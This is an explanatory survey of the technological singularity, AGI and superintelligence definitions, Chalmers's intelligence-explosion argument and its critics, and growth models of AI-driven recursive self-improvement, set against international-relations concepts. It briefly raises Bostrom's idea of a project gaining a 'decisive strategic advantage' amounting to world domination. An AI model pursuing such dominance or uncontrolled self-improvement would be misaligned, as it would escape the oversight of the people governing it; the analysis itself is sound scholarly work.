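# The technological singularity, artificial general intelligence and international relations

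## What "singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "AGI" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), advances so fast that people can no longer foresee or control its effects on their societies. In the best-known version, AI systems take over AI research, each one helps build a better successor, and capabilities rise faster than people and governments can follow. This would also affect relations between states, because the first country to reach it might gain far more than a commercial lead.

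In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of "singularity" and found that many authors mixed several of them. The three that dominate the literature are accelerating technological change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion. Few if any writers forecast a mathematical singularity, in which a modelled quantity goes to infinity. But Sandberg blamed this meaning for much of the confusion, because some readers assume that everybody means it and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

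### Four senses of "singularity"

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this context is in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). In a single sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. He gave no equation or mechanism and did not mention thinking machines.

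The statistician I. J. Good introduced machine intelligence to the discussion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The philosopher David Chalmers later developed Good's brief argument into a formal one.

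Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the word "singularity" famous. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described the essential event as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, whether through AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biology. He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals, and at that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) remarks that Vinge did not pursue whatever mathematical meaning von Neumann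 may have had in mind.

Writers disagree about how predictable the world would be after a singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), distinguished the modest claim that a world with smarter-than-human minds would differ in kind from the present one from the bold claim that nobody could predict anything about it. The argument for the bold claim is that predicting where the chess computer Deep Blue will move requires playing as well as Deep Blue. But a spectator who cannot predict a single move can still predict who will win. Governments would also make many important decisions, such as whether to race, bargain or attack, before any point at which prediction became impossible, while ordinary reasoning about interests and fears still applied.

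The inventor Ray Kurzweil emphasised acceleration. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes a future period in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life, with people merging with their machines. Kurzweil estimated from historical trends that the rate of progress doubles every decade. By this estimate, the twentieth century achieved about twenty years' worth of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and the twenty-first would achieve some 20,000 years' worth. Kurzweil devised the "year of progress" unit himself, and the figure is more useful as an illustration of compounding than as a measurement.

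A mathematical singularity is a property of an equation. Suppose some quantity takes a year to double, then six months, then three months, and so on. The intervals add up to two years, so the quantity passes every finite level before the two years are out, and its curve climbs towards a vertical line, called an asymptote. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that futurists adopted the word "singularity" from this kind of growth. Ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, has no singularity. People can use an equation that has one without believing that the quantity will become infinite. Sandberg quotes the view that the singular point signals an abrupt change of regime, at which the equation stops applying.

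Kurzweil forecast a Singularity, but not a singularity in the mathematical sense, in which a quantity becomes infinite at a finite time. In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he worked through equations that do produce such a vertical asymptote, but he preferred doubly exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. He wrote that infinite knowledge was hard to imagine given finite matter and energy, and that doubly exponential growth matched his data. One of his formulas is W = exp(eᵗ), where W stands for knowledge and t for time. It gives about 3 at t = 0, 15 at t = 1, 1,600 at t = 2 and 530 million at t = 3, and it remains finite at every date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a whole class of growth rates like this, faster than exponential but without an asymptote.

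Kurzweil also gave little weight to Vinge's horizon. He predicted that around 2049 a thousand dollars would buy the computing capacity of all human brains combined. Yudkowsky objected to such forecasts because anyone who extends today's trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI assumes that its effects are predictable and that it will not speed up those trends.

The remaining combinations are just as possible. Sandberg described a case in which machine intelligence improves at a constant rate and overtakes the human level. People would then face minds smarter than their own, which would make prediction difficult, even though progress had not accelerated. An intelligence explosion could run into physical limits, as Yudkowsky expected, and never approach infinity. The economist Michael Kremer's population model, in which more people produce more technology and more technology supports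 more people, reaches infinity at a finite date without involving AI.

### Recursive self-improvement and the spread of the vocabulary

Good's explosion depends on a feedback loop now called recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky developed the idea from 2001 onwards under the label "seed AI", meaning a system built to improve itself. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) trace the term to him and say its distinguishing feature is that the system gets better at improving itself as well as at its tasks. They describe recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process it drives, and a singularity as the supposed end state.

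In their own survey of the evidence, they find that nearly all current self-improving language models tune their performance within a fixed method and meet diminishing returns, and that no deployed system has convincingly improved the method of improvement itself. This is a strict standard because it concerns a single system working on itself. Recursive self-improvement is now commonly used in a broader sense, to mean AI doing part or all of the work of building a more capable AI, which then does the same. Human researchers may still do the rest. Researchers have begun to classify the resulting intelligence explosions by their inputs. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes one that better software can drive alone, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and one that needs it to improve chip production as well.

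In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas to a much wider academic and political readership with his book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thought the word "singularity" had acquired too many meanings, and he mostly avoided it. He called the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff", which could be fast or slow. He also asked whether the first project to complete this transition might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for world domination.

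AI companies brought the older word, "singularity", back into use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025, and in July 2026 he said that "we are now in the singularity". In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. Executives who sell AI have an interest in such announcements, and the word has several meanings. Altman described a single exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. This is accelerating change in Kurzweil's sense, which implies neither a vertical asymptote nor a point beyond which prediction is impossible.

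Government bodies now use these terms too. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats every grandmaster. One of the earliest uses of the phrase is in the physicist Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), where it means systems that could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The congressional commission used a much more demanding definition,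 systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which most writers would call superintelligence.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive fields. Vinge distinguished a "weak" kind, a human-like mind that runs much faster, from a "strong" kind that thinks better as well as faster. He doubted that running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand dog-years would lead to any human insight. Faster computers could produce the weak kind once someone had built a human-level system, but it is much less clear what would produce the strong kind.

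Neither term has an agreed test. The definition of AGI leaves open which tasks count, how many of them make up "most", whose performance sets the standard, and whether the system must also be reliable and affordable. Two honest examiners could answer these questions differently and so disagree about whether the same system is AGI. Exam results may also be a poor guide to how well a system would do real work. Vinge guessed in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. People also tend to change the standard as machines improve. Garry Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later, and Kurzweil complained that sceptics treat whatever machines still do badly as something only humans will ever do well.

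To test for superintelligence, people would have to set problems and judge answers beyond their own abilities. They could check some answers, such as a won game or a mathematical proof that a simple program verifies line by line, but they could not check a superhuman military or economic strategy until events had played out. This complicates diplomacy because a treaty on AGI would have no clear trigger, and one government might believe that a rival had reached AGI while the rival sincerely denied it.

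### Terms from international relations

No court or police force could settle that quarrel, because no authority stands above states to enforce rules among them. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, by which they do not mean chaos. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia continued them because nobody had the power to make it obey.

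States in this position tend to guard against any one of them becoming strong enough to dominate the rest, either by arming themselves or by forming alliances. Both this behaviour and the rough equality it can produce are called the balance of power. In 1813, for example, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia combined against Napoleon's France despite their quarrels with one another.

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making an adversary expect to lose more than it would gain, and it works only if the adversary believes the threat. During the Cold War, the United States kept a garrison in West Berlin that was far too small to hold the city, but a Soviet assault would have killed American soldiers and so risked a much larger war.

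Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Britain has kept at least one missile submarine hidden at sea since 1969 for this purpose. If an enemy could destroy a state's whole arsenal in a surprise attack, that state would have reason to fire early in a crisis, and the enemy would have reason to strike before it did.

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe, and they respond in kind, leaving all of them less secure. Before 1914, Germany built a battle fleet that it justified as protection for its trade and coast. Britain, which depended on imports by sea, saw the fleet as a threat to its survival and built warships faster. Historians still disagree about how defensive Germany's aims were, and British ministers had less information than historians do now because they had to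 judge those aims largely by the number of German warships.

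## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

The best-known argument that AI capability could jump suddenly is still I. J. Good's from 1965. Good reasoned that a machine better than every person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Chalmers (2010) spelled out the next step in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first such machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. But it is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

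The argument so far implies a series of improvements but does not establish how large they would be. If each improvement is much smaller than the last, AI may never get far above the human level. Most of the dispute is about the size of these improvements.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. What he called simply "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

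1. There will be human-level AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

It follows that there will be superintelligence before too long. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thought "within years" was also reasonable for the later steps. His conclusion is therefore much weaker than the popular picture of a machine that becomes superintelligent within days.

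Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they already have to create other intelligent systems. Examples would be a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because the argument would be nearly empty if a defeater were anything that prevented a singularity.

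He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. People or machines might choose not to build the next system, or might stop others from building it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government would probably not try to prevent such AI, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. The condition "absent defeaters" therefore depends partly on how states behave.

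### Reaching the human level and passing it

Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

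Some philosophers reply that a simulated brain would not really understand anything. Chalmers set this aside by judging intelligence entirely by behaviour, which is also what would matter to a rival state. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised an objection to the evolutionary argument that is harder to answer. Creatures who ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live where it did evolve, even if that almost never happens. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers accepted that the evolutionary argument should play only a secondary role.

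The equivalence premise is less controversial now than it was then. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but rejects what is supposed to follow from that. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) writes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure will stay beyond AI's reach for long.

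The extension premise depends on how people get to human-level AI. Chalmers argued that they will probably use an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, and neither is copying a brain, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning seems extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that a small extension is enough to get from human-level AI to AI+, and this seems right.

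An opponent could still argue that human intelligence is at or near a maximum, or that people can build minds as good as their own but no better. Chalmers found both ideas implausible, since it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached a ceiling. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord raises a more specific worry about present methods. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and performance may level off where no such check exists. AI could then pass the best humans in mathematics and programming well before it passed them in a field like diplomacy.

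### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supported the amplification premise by turning Good's reasoning into a proof by induction. In the proof, δ is the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ system and its creator. If each system can create a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, and if enough steps of size δ add up to superintelligence, then the series of systems will reach superintelligence.

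The argument depends most on the premise that a significantly more intelligent system can always create something significantly more intelligent than its predecessor could. Chalmers called this a proportionality thesis, the idea that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

The conclusion depends on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, and each system is 10% more intelligent than the last, the series reaches that level in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every system is still more intelligent than its creator, but the series levels off about 21% above where it began.

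Chalmers needs only one type of system for which the thesis holds long enough, so it need not hold for ever or for every kind of mind. The thesis also does not set a timescale, and "soon after" comes from a separate assumption that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

Chalmers offered little evidence for the thesis itself. He suggested that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to so many breakthroughs that the next gain would be larger than 10%. He also wrote that Alan Turing and an average person differed relatively little in their ability to design things, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

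Thorstad objects that this example is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns stay high over many rounds. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. And Turing's machines probably couldn't design anything, so they were hardly the start of a series. These criticisms seem decisive against the example, but they don't settle whether the thesis is true. Chalmers himself had called the thesis perhaps the most promising target for opponents.

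In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defends the amplification premise differently. He models the rate at which intelligence grows as the design effort going into AI ("optimisation power") divided by the effort that each further unit of improvement takes ("recalcitrance"). In one of his models, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He supports the falling recalcitrance with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he treats as the product of roughly constant effort. But Thorstad cites economists' estimates that the research needed for each doubling grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so on this evidence recalcitrance has been rising.

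### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad's own case against the hypothesis begins with the burden of proof. Growth rarely stays exponential or faster across several orders of magnitude, and such trends often flatten, so a claim that one will continue needs strong evidence. A famous 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to infinity in 2026, but the United Nations now projects about 11 billion people in 2100.

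This demand is fair, but it weakens the case for Bostrom's timescale of months more than the case for Chalmers's timescale of decades. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for most versions of the hypothesis. That rate would still be fast enough for Chalmers's version, and probably fast enough to alarm defence ministries.

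He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He thinks replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. Chalmers had already called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but replied that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion. That is a reasonable retreat from the original conclusion. The loop keeps going only if AI research labour grows faster than the problems get harder.

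A single bottleneck can also limit a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Improving hardware involves mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can quickly make thousands of times more efficient. Thorstad concludes that one bottleneck would halt an explosion, but his arithmetic supports only a limit on how quickly each round of improvement can go. A process with a minimum time per round can still continue for many rounds. Ord finds that if each round still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth would settle into a steady exponential.

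Physical limits are the next difficulty. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and pushing more energy through a circuit of fixed size eventually overheats it. Chalmers accepted that physics sets limits but saw little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near them. His reply defends the conclusion, because limits far above the human level would still allow superintelligence. It doesn't rebut Thorstad's more modest point that growth will probably slow while engineers look for ways around each obstacle.

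Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

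### What it would mean for intelligence to double

The straight line for progress in chess depends on the scale used. Players' strength is usually given in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its odds against an opponent of its original strength will be about 10 to 1 after ten years, 100 to 1 after twenty and 1,000 to 1 after thirty. Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds. The same progress is therefore linear in Elo and exponential in the odds of winning, and neither description is more correct.

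This weakens Thorstad's last objection, at least for chess and Go, but it doesn't help his opponents much, because any claim that AI is improving exponentially also depends on a choice of scale.

Ord's other example is reliability. A system that gets 90% of its tasks right fails on average once in ten tasks. At 99% it fails once in a hundred, and at 99.9% once in a thousand. At 100% it never fails, so the mean time between failures is infinite. A plot of the mean time between failures would rise towards a vertical asymptote, while a plot of accuracy would simply reach 100%. Ord compares this to what physicists call a coordinate singularity, which comes from how something is measured. He warns that the "time horizon" from the evaluation organisation METR, which tracks the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, behaves somewhat like this. Even an infinite time horizon would mean perfect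 reliability only on the kinds of task in the test.

A claim that intelligence has doubled means very little without a scale, because intelligence has no agreed unit or zero. When the temperature rises from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the number doubles, but in Fahrenheit it only goes from 50 to 68. We can check claims that computing speed has doubled, or the number of copies of a model that a company runs, or the number of tasks the model completes per dollar.

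The proportionality thesis has the same weakness. Chalmers admitted that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithm, on which it fails. He responded by allowing only measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence, but intuition probably cannot distinguish a 10% gain from a 5% one. The 49 generations in the earlier calculation are only as meaningful as the 10% figure used to calculate them. Some questions do not depend on the choice of scale, including whether each system can design a better one and whether the series stalls before some definite achievement, such as running a chip factory without human staff.

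Chalmers also restated the argument without the word "intelligence". In its place he used a capacity that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a second that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If better programmers can create still better programmers, and scientific reasoning improves along with programming, both capacities will explode.

This version avoids a single scale of intelligence, but it depends on how strongly the two capacities are linked. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives a reason for caution about that link. It argues against ranking all minds on one line from less to more intelligent, and predicts that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. Chalmers called the strength of such links an open question, and said that the ability to wage war or make peace, for example, might not keep up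 with programming ability.

### Chollet's objection from the environment

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea that intelligence is a property of a brain or a program on its own. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he describes the brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and says the environment is what currently limits human intelligence. On this view, a person with Turing's brain born in the Stone Age would not have designed a computer, and a better brain would not have helped.

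Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. This is a weak argument against superintelligence, because most of those possible problems have no pattern, whereas the actual world has many. Humans also overtook the other apes without being good at every conceivable task.

The objection about the environment is harder to dismiss. In 2012 Chalmers answered similar objections from critics who stressed bodies and culture. He replied that engineers could give an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings as well. Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers in the explosion treat intelligence as a superpower with almost supernatural control over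 its environment, and Yudkowsky called this "a good description of a human". He also now regarded recursive self-improvement as only one part of the wider question of how a cognitive system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation. Programs that played Go had just improved very quickly without rewriting themselves.

These replies show that dependence on an environment doesn't limit an AI to human-level intelligence, but not that an AI could improve as fast as it can think. An AI in a laboratory would still have to wait for experiments to finish and chips to arrive. The environment may also limit what intelligence can achieve. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* mentions writers who argue that a complex world is only partly predictable, no matter how intelligent the predictor is. A superhuman strategist might still be unable to predict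 what a foreign leader will do next month.

### A program that rewrites itself, or a company that builds its successor

Chollet's objection is strongest against the idea of a program alone on a computer that keeps rewriting its own code. Chalmers mentioned a theoretical design of this kind, Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", which nobody had yet implemented. AI companies are trying a different approach, in which staff use the current model to write code, run experiments and prepare training data, and then train a new model on a large stock of chips. The company already contains much of the environment that Chollet says an isolated mind would lack.

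People use "recursive self-improvement" for both. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group on the subject at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group soon had to ask whether the term still applies if people do some of the steps. Conitzer thought AI was already speeding up the work in this partial sense.

Chalmers's premises fit the company better than the solitary program, but none of them fits it exactly. The equivalence premise involves no loop, since people can build human-level AI themselves. In the extension premise, "we" will be able to extend the method, which describes a company whether or not its models help much. The amplification premise is about systems that create successors rather than edit themselves. But in that premise each AI is the sole creator of the next one, while in a company the creator is the whole organisation, including its staff, data and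 chips.

The proportionality thesis then becomes a claim about organisations. A model that is 10% better at research will not make its company 10% better at building models if something else mostly limits the company's progress. Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic applies here too. If people do a tenth of the work and can't do it any faster, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole process only tenfold. Chalmers's argument comes close to describing the company only when AI does nearly all the work.

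The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that no AI architecture had ever shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. Even if he was right, this is evidence about systems that improve without people, and a company can use AI to speed up its research long before it has such a system. The amplification premise also requires a successor that is better than its creator, so it is not enough for AI to carry out all the steps of building another AI. Conitzer, using an ordinary account, asked an AI to train a language model from scratch. It did the whole job from a single prompt and then improved the result, but the new model was far less capable than the AI that built it.

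Conitzer attributed much of the difference to scale, because an ordinary user gets very little computing power. Scale also matters to governments, because a company's loop runs on chips, electricity and skilled staff, which a state can count, tax or cut off. A program that improved itself on the hardware it already had would give outsiders much less to observe.

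## When self-improvement accelerates, fades or hits a limit

Progress at a company that uses AI to build better AI may speed up, slow down or settle at a steady pace, depending on how much each improvement helps with the next. Researchers usually study this process with a model adapted from one that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how technology grows across a whole economy. Many of them avoid measuring intelligence by tracking software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company can get out of a given stock of chips.

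### The growth model

Twenty researchers usually make less than twice as much progress as ten, because some duplicate others' work or wait for others' results. The model represents this with a number λ (lambda), normally between 0 and 1. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of research by 2 to the power λ. The pace doubles if λ is 1, and becomes about 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.6.

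Researchers also use up the easier ideas first. A second number, β (beta), measures how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find. Each time the software's efficiency doubles, the percentage growth rate that the same researchers can achieve is divided by 2 to the power β. If β is 0.4, each doubling cuts that rate by about a quarter.

If A is software efficiency and L is the number of researchers, the two effects combine into one equation, in which θ is a constant for how productive each researcher is:

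growth rate of A = θ × L^λ ÷ A^β

Now suppose AI does all the research. The number of AI researchers a company can run is its computing power, C, multiplied by its software efficiency, A. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Replacing L with C × A gives:

growth rate of A = θ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

This is the proportional growth rate of A. The increase in A each period is that rate multiplied by A, so it is proportional to A^(1+λ−β).

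Suppose the stock of chips stays fixed. When efficiency doubles, the larger workforce speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, while harder ideas slow it down by a factor of 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Growth is a steady exponential if r is exactly 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research, but Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which passes 1 at the same point but otherwise has a different value. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2. The published estimates of r discussed below are all of the ratio.

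Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 6 months, which is close to the recent pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the computation needed to train a model to a given performance has been falling roughly threefold a year, so efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months.

With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. The first takes 6 months, the second 5.2 and the third 4.5. After ten doublings, at about 35 months, the software is a thousand times as efficient as it was at first. In the model, infinitely many more doublings follow within the next year, so efficiency becomes infinite at about 46 months.

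If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. Progress never stops, but the first ten doublings together take about ten years and the eleventh takes two. A change of only 0.2 in each number therefore separates a runaway process from one that fades, and nobody can measure either number that precisely.

This model describes many copies of a capable researcher rather than a more intelligent one. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that helped more.

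### How long each round takes

The model reaches infinity at 46 months only because its doubling times shrink to days, then seconds, and continue toward zero. A company could not improve its systems that quickly, because it has to train and test each new one. Suppose that each round of the loop doubles efficiency and takes at least 3 months. In the accelerating example, the first five doublings take 23 months and the sixth takes exactly 3. Every later doubling also takes 3 months, so growth is only exponential from then on. At month 46, when the original model gives an infinite value, efficiency is about 4,000 times its starting level and still growing sixteenfold a year.

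Ord calls the time taken by one round of improvement the generation time, and he argues that it determines whether a feedback loop can produce a mathematical singularity. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, gave an early example in which AI had taken over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computing speed took two years, each later doubling would take half as long as the one before, because the AI researchers would run twice as fast. The generation time would shrink towards zero, and the researchers would reach infinite speed after four years. This toy model ignores the growing difficulty of improving chips and the time it takes to manufacture them.

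By Ord's theorem, a feedback loop produces a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in capability add up to infinity. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations happen before any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, capability at that date is finite. If infinitely many generations fit into a finite time but their gains add up to a finite amount, capability levels off.

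A singularity requires the generation time to shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds of self-improvement fit into a finite time. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. A thousand rounds then take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14. The total keeps growing without limit, so there is no singularity, even if every round multiplies capability by an astronomical factor. If the second round instead takes a quarter of a year, the third a ninth and the fourth a sixteenth, infinitely many rounds fit into about 20 months. Capability would then become infinite even if each round added only one unit.

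A falling doubling time is therefore weaker evidence of a vertical asymptote than it may seem. Suppose each round of a self-improvement loop takes 3 months. The first round doubles efficiency, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. The doubling time halves with every round, yet efficiency is finite at every date because only four rounds fit into a year. Ord also considers a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Like Kurzweil's doubly exponential growth, this pattern is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote.

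Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum. An AI can rewrite the prompts and tools around a model in seconds, but the gains will probably soon run out if the model itself stays the same. Designing a better way to train models takes months. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the current method of printing the finest circuits on chips, could take decades. He suggests governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

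If these times have a minimum, and each round still multiplies capability by the same factor, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. At the start, human researchers produce ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. It then slows as capability approaches a ceiling.

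The growth model has no such ceiling, because harder ideas slow research but never stop it. Ord lists several things that might impose one in practice, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data. An explosion could therefore end well below the highest intelligence that physics allows, and two explosions that began with different systems could end at different levels. If rival states each had one, the state that finished second might not catch up simply by waiting.

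None of this makes fast exponential progress safe. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no acceleration after that, a company would make ten years of progress every year. That may not be much different from a true singularity for a government that needs two years to pass a law.

### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both grow at constant rates, the added research effort must be just enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the ratio of the two growth rates equals λ/β. For example, if research effort grew by 20% a year and efficiency by 30%, r would be about 1.5.

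Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested this shortcut on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They worked out how much less computing power each new version needed to play as well as an older one, and they measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives an r of about 2.4 and suggests strong acceleration. They then applied a better method to the same data, fitting the full model to 255 data points and allowing for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. This gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15), which suggests that the loop would probably fade.

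They had much less data for four other kinds of software. For each, they used a single figure for how fast efficiency had improved over the whole period, and measured research effort by the number of people who had published on the subject. They combined these figures with deliberately vague starting assumptions about λ and β.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
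| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but the whole range is above 1 only for SAT solvers. The two fields closest to modern AI, computer vision and reinforcement learning, have medians of about 1.5. Erdil and colleagues warn that the results depend on how they counted researchers, and that they had too little data to check whether the model fits these fields.

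The same authors fitted the model to the productivity of the American economy from 1948 to 2014. They got an r of about 0.25, far too low for a loop that runs on research alone. But productivity and research effort rose so closely together that the 66 years of data were equivalent to only about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. The authors could not even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. This uncertainty weakens the case for both low and high returns.

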